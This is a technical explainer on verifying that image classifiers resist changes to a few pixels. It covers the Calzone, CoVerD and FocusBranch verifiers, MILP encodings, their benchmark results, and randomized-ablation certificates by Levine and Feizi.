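Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Dana Drachsler-Cohen presented the verifier Calzone at the software conference SPLASH in 2023. Calzone lets every pixel in a block change at once and computes the ordinary bound for a box. If the proof fails, it covers the block with smaller blocks and tries again. It sends blocks with only k pixels to an exact solver. Before it starts, Calzone tests random blocks of different sizes to estimate how often the proof succeeds at each size and how long it takes, then chooses the sequence of sizes with the lowest expected time.

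*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced CoVerD, which also allows blocks of unequal size. Deleting pixel 7 from the example above gives such a design, since three of the blocks shrink to pairs and the list still covers every pair of the remaining six pixels. CoVerD chooses among candidate designs by predicting the spread of their block sizes, without building each one first. It cut verification time by an average factor of up to 5.1 compared with Calzone.

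Both programs prove more than they need to. To clear a block of 50 pixels, they must show that the decision survives even if all 50 change. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen gave CoVerD their tighter bound, which allows only k changes within each block, so larger blocks pass. They tested it on eight networks, each with the largest pixel budget CoVerD had previously handled (three to six pixels). On images where no flip existed, the new version was 1.24 to 7.07 times faster, with a geometric mean of 3.16. On images where a flip did exist, the results were mixed, with the new version slightly slower on some networks. The tests used eight graphics processors, with a limit of five hours per image.

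### A focus set and a level

Every subproblem in these verifiers confines all the changed pixels to one block. FocusBranch relaxes this restriction by giving each subproblem, called a node, a focus set S and a level l. If k pixels may change, the node covers every change with at most k − l pixels outside S, so a covered change that uses the full budget has at least l pixels inside S.

In the paper's example, an image has eight pixels and four may change. The node with focus set {1, 3, 7, 8} and level 2 covers a change to pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, because only 5 and 6 lie outside the focus set. It doesn't cover a change to pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7, because 2, 4 and 5 all lie outside.

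When FocusBranch can't prove a node safe, it splits the node in one of two ways:

- If the focus set has more than l pixels (a super node), FocusBranch replaces it with smaller blocks that together contain every set of l pixels from it. The level stays the same. The node above becomes three nodes at level 2, with focus sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}.
- If the focus set has exactly l pixels (a concrete node), each new node adds one more pixel and raises the level by one. The node with focus set {1, 3} and level 2 becomes six nodes at level 3, which add pixel 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8.

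The new nodes together cover exactly the same changes as the old one, so the old node is safe if they all are.

Proving concrete nodes safe at low levels can avoid many bound computations. With 784 pixels and a budget of five, proving a pair safe at level 2 rules out all 79 million five-pixel sets that contain it. If every pair were proved safe, FocusBranch would compute 306,936 bounds instead of 2.4 trillion. Even if some pairs fail, it can still use the successful proofs at later levels. For example, it drops {1, 3, 7} without computing its bound if any of the pairs {1, 3}, {1, 7} or {3, 7} has been proved safe.

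### The bound for a node

The worst case of a linear function over a node also has a simple formula. FocusBranch takes the l largest contributions from the focus set, then the k − l largest from all the pixels that are left, inside or outside it. Suppose the eight pixels can lower the margin by these amounts (the numbers are invented, but they select the same pixels as the paper's example):

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
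|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drop in margin | 5 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

For the node with focus set {1, 3, 7, 8} and level 2, the formula takes pixels 1 and 7, then pixels 2 and 4, for a total drop of 5 + 4 + 9 + 8 = 26. Without the node's restriction, the worst four pixels would be 2, 4, 5 and 6, with a total drop of 30. If the linear bound on the margin starts at 28, it proves this node safe but not the whole l0 ball.

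FocusBranch uses the formula at every layer as well as for the final margin. Narrower ranges in the early layers let the straight lines fit the ReLU functions more closely, so the restriction usually helps more than you would expect from this single sum.

### Choosing where to start

A node with an empty focus set and level 0 covers the entire l0 ball. So does a node whose focus set contains every pixel, whatever its level. FocusBranch can therefore start at any level from 0 to k and still reach a complete proof. If it starts at level 0, it adds pixels to the focus set one at a time. If it starts at level k, all the changed pixels must lie in the focus set, and the method becomes CoVerD with the tighter bound. If it starts at a level in between, it can use blocks to cover the first few pixels and then add the others one at a time.

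To choose a level, FocusBranch samples nodes of many sizes at each level, up to 800 per size, and estimates how often they pass and how long each bound takes to compute. It then picks the level and block sizes with the lowest predicted running time. Because the samples affect only the plan, a bad estimate can waste time but can't lead to a false proof.

The choice of starting level depends strongly on the type of network. Nearly all successful runs started below level k on most fully connected networks, but at level k on convolutional networks. A convolutional filter covers a small patch of the image, so many of the linear bounds depend on only a few pixels. A single changed pixel outside the focus set can be the most damaging of those few, which makes nodes at lower levels almost as hard to prove safe as the whole image.

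On one fully connected network with a budget of five, the full method verified 61 of 70 images. It verified 49 when Deng and colleagues forced it to start at level 0, and 56 when they forced it to start at level 5.

### The exact solver

A concrete node at level k has no room for further splitting. Its k pixels are the only ones that may change. If the bound still fails, FocusBranch describes the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), the kind of program that finds exact minima for tree ensembles. Deng and colleagues take the formulation from Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake (2019). Suppose a unit's total z lies between −L and U. The program represents its output y with one extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1:

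y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U × a, y ≤ z + L × (1 − a)

The constraints force y to equal z when a is 1 and to be 0 when a is 0. Bound propagation supplies L and U, and a unit that is certain to stay on or off needs no extra variable. The solver then searches for new pixel values that bring the margin to zero or below. With unlimited time, FocusBranch would always either find such values or prove that none exist, but the problem is NP-complete and the search can take very long.

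A MILP can also handle the whole image at once. One way is to give each pixel a variable that is 1 if the pixel may change and limit the sum to k. Minimising the sum instead would give the smallest number of pixels that must change. Deng and colleagues tested a pure MILP with budgets of three to six pixels. On the six fully connected networks, it verified 1,245 of 1,817 cases, compared with 1,599 for FocusBranch. CoVerD with the tighter bound verified 1,235, so covering designs gave no clear advantage over a general-purpose solver on networks this small. On convolutional networks, the pure MILP verified no cases.

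FocusBranch needed the solver in only 7.4% of the cases that it verified.

### How many images it verified

Deng and colleagues first ran σ-zero to find images that a few pixels could flip, and excluded these along with any that other searches had broken. The images left over are the candidates, and each verifier had 30 minutes for each one. These are the totals for the eleven networks tested with all four budgets:

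| Pixels allowed | Candidates | Verified by FocusBranch | Verified by CoVerD with the tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

The original CoVerD verified 100 with five pixels. FocusBranch's rate falls from 87% at five pixels to 57% at six, and from 59% to 9% on the hardest network, which classifies clothes.

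These rates would be lower if the attackable images were included. The eleven networks classified 1,058 images correctly. With a budget of five, 318 of these had a known attack, FocusBranch proved 641 (61%) safe, and 99 remained undecided.

Running both programs without parallel computation helps show how much of the improvement comes from the new nodes. Deng and colleagues did this mostly with budgets of five and six. FocusBranch still verified 292 cases to CoVerD's 197 on fully connected networks, but 140 to CoVerD's 155 on convolutional networks. Its lead on convolutional networks in the main test came mainly from batching, which lets a graphics processor bound many nodes at once. Five of the six fully connected networks had also been trained against few-pixel changes, which generally makes proofs easier.

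All eleven networks are tiny by current standards, with 384 to 4,504 neurons. Deng and colleagues also tried a larger MNIST network, with 34,688 neurons, on ten images. They allowed changes to only three pixels and limited each image to an hour. Nine images were candidates, and FocusBranch verified eight. The CIFAR-10 test was also limited to three pixels and ten images. Five were candidates, and FocusBranch verified four. Three colour pixels contain nine values, which makes the bounds much looser. Exact verification therefore remains far below the 20-pixel budgets used to test defended CIFAR-10 networks.

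A formal proof also depends on correct software. The package auto_LiRPA reported some images as safe even though attacks within the budget were already known. Its mathematics was sound, but its code was written for inputs between 0 and 1, and some of the networks rescale their inputs. Attacks can catch such errors, since a single flip inside a supposedly safe l0 ball shows that the result is wrong.

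### Randomised ablation

Certificates exist for much larger networks, but they apply to a different classifier. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide most of an image at random and have a network classify the rest. They repeat this thousands of times and return the label with the most votes. A few altered pixels can affect only the votes in which at least one of them is visible.

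If an image has d pixels, each vote sees s of them, and an attacker changes r, the chance that a vote sees a changed pixel is:

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, s) / C(d, s)

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s pixels from d. No class can gain or lose more than a share Δ of the votes. If the winning class still has more than half after losing Δ, the attacker can't change the result.

For an MNIST digit with 45 visible pixels, Δ is about 0.38 when eight pixels change. A class with more than 88% of the votes is then safe against any eight-pixel change. Even a unanimous vote can't give a certificate for more than 11 pixels, because Δ passes one half at 12. Showing fewer pixels lowers Δ, but it also makes each vote less accurate. Levine and Feizi tried several values of s, and these gave the largest median certificates:

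| Dataset | Visible pixels | Median certificate | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 8 pixels | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 7 pixels | 78.3% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 16 pixels | 61.0% | 76.2% |

The network's input has to mark which pixels are hidden. A competing method by Guang-He Lee and colleagues replaced the hidden pixels with random values instead of marking them, and its median certificates were only 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet.

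Ablation scales to ImageNet because it only runs the network, about 11,000 times per certificate, and never analyses its internals. It estimates the vote shares from random samples, so each certificate holds with at least 95% confidence, whereas a completed FocusBranch proof has no sampling error. The formula also assumes that every vote in which a changed pixel is visible could change in the attacker's favour, so the true minimum may be well above the certified number. When Levine and Feizi ran the Pointwise attack on 275 MNIST digits, it needed a median of 31 pixels to defeat the vote.

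The eight-pixel certificate on MNIST is a lower bound only for the voting classifier and doesn't apply to an ordinary network that sees the whole image. CornerSearch flipped the decisions of one such network on MNIST by changing a median of seven pixels, so a certificate of eight would be false for a typical digit on that network.
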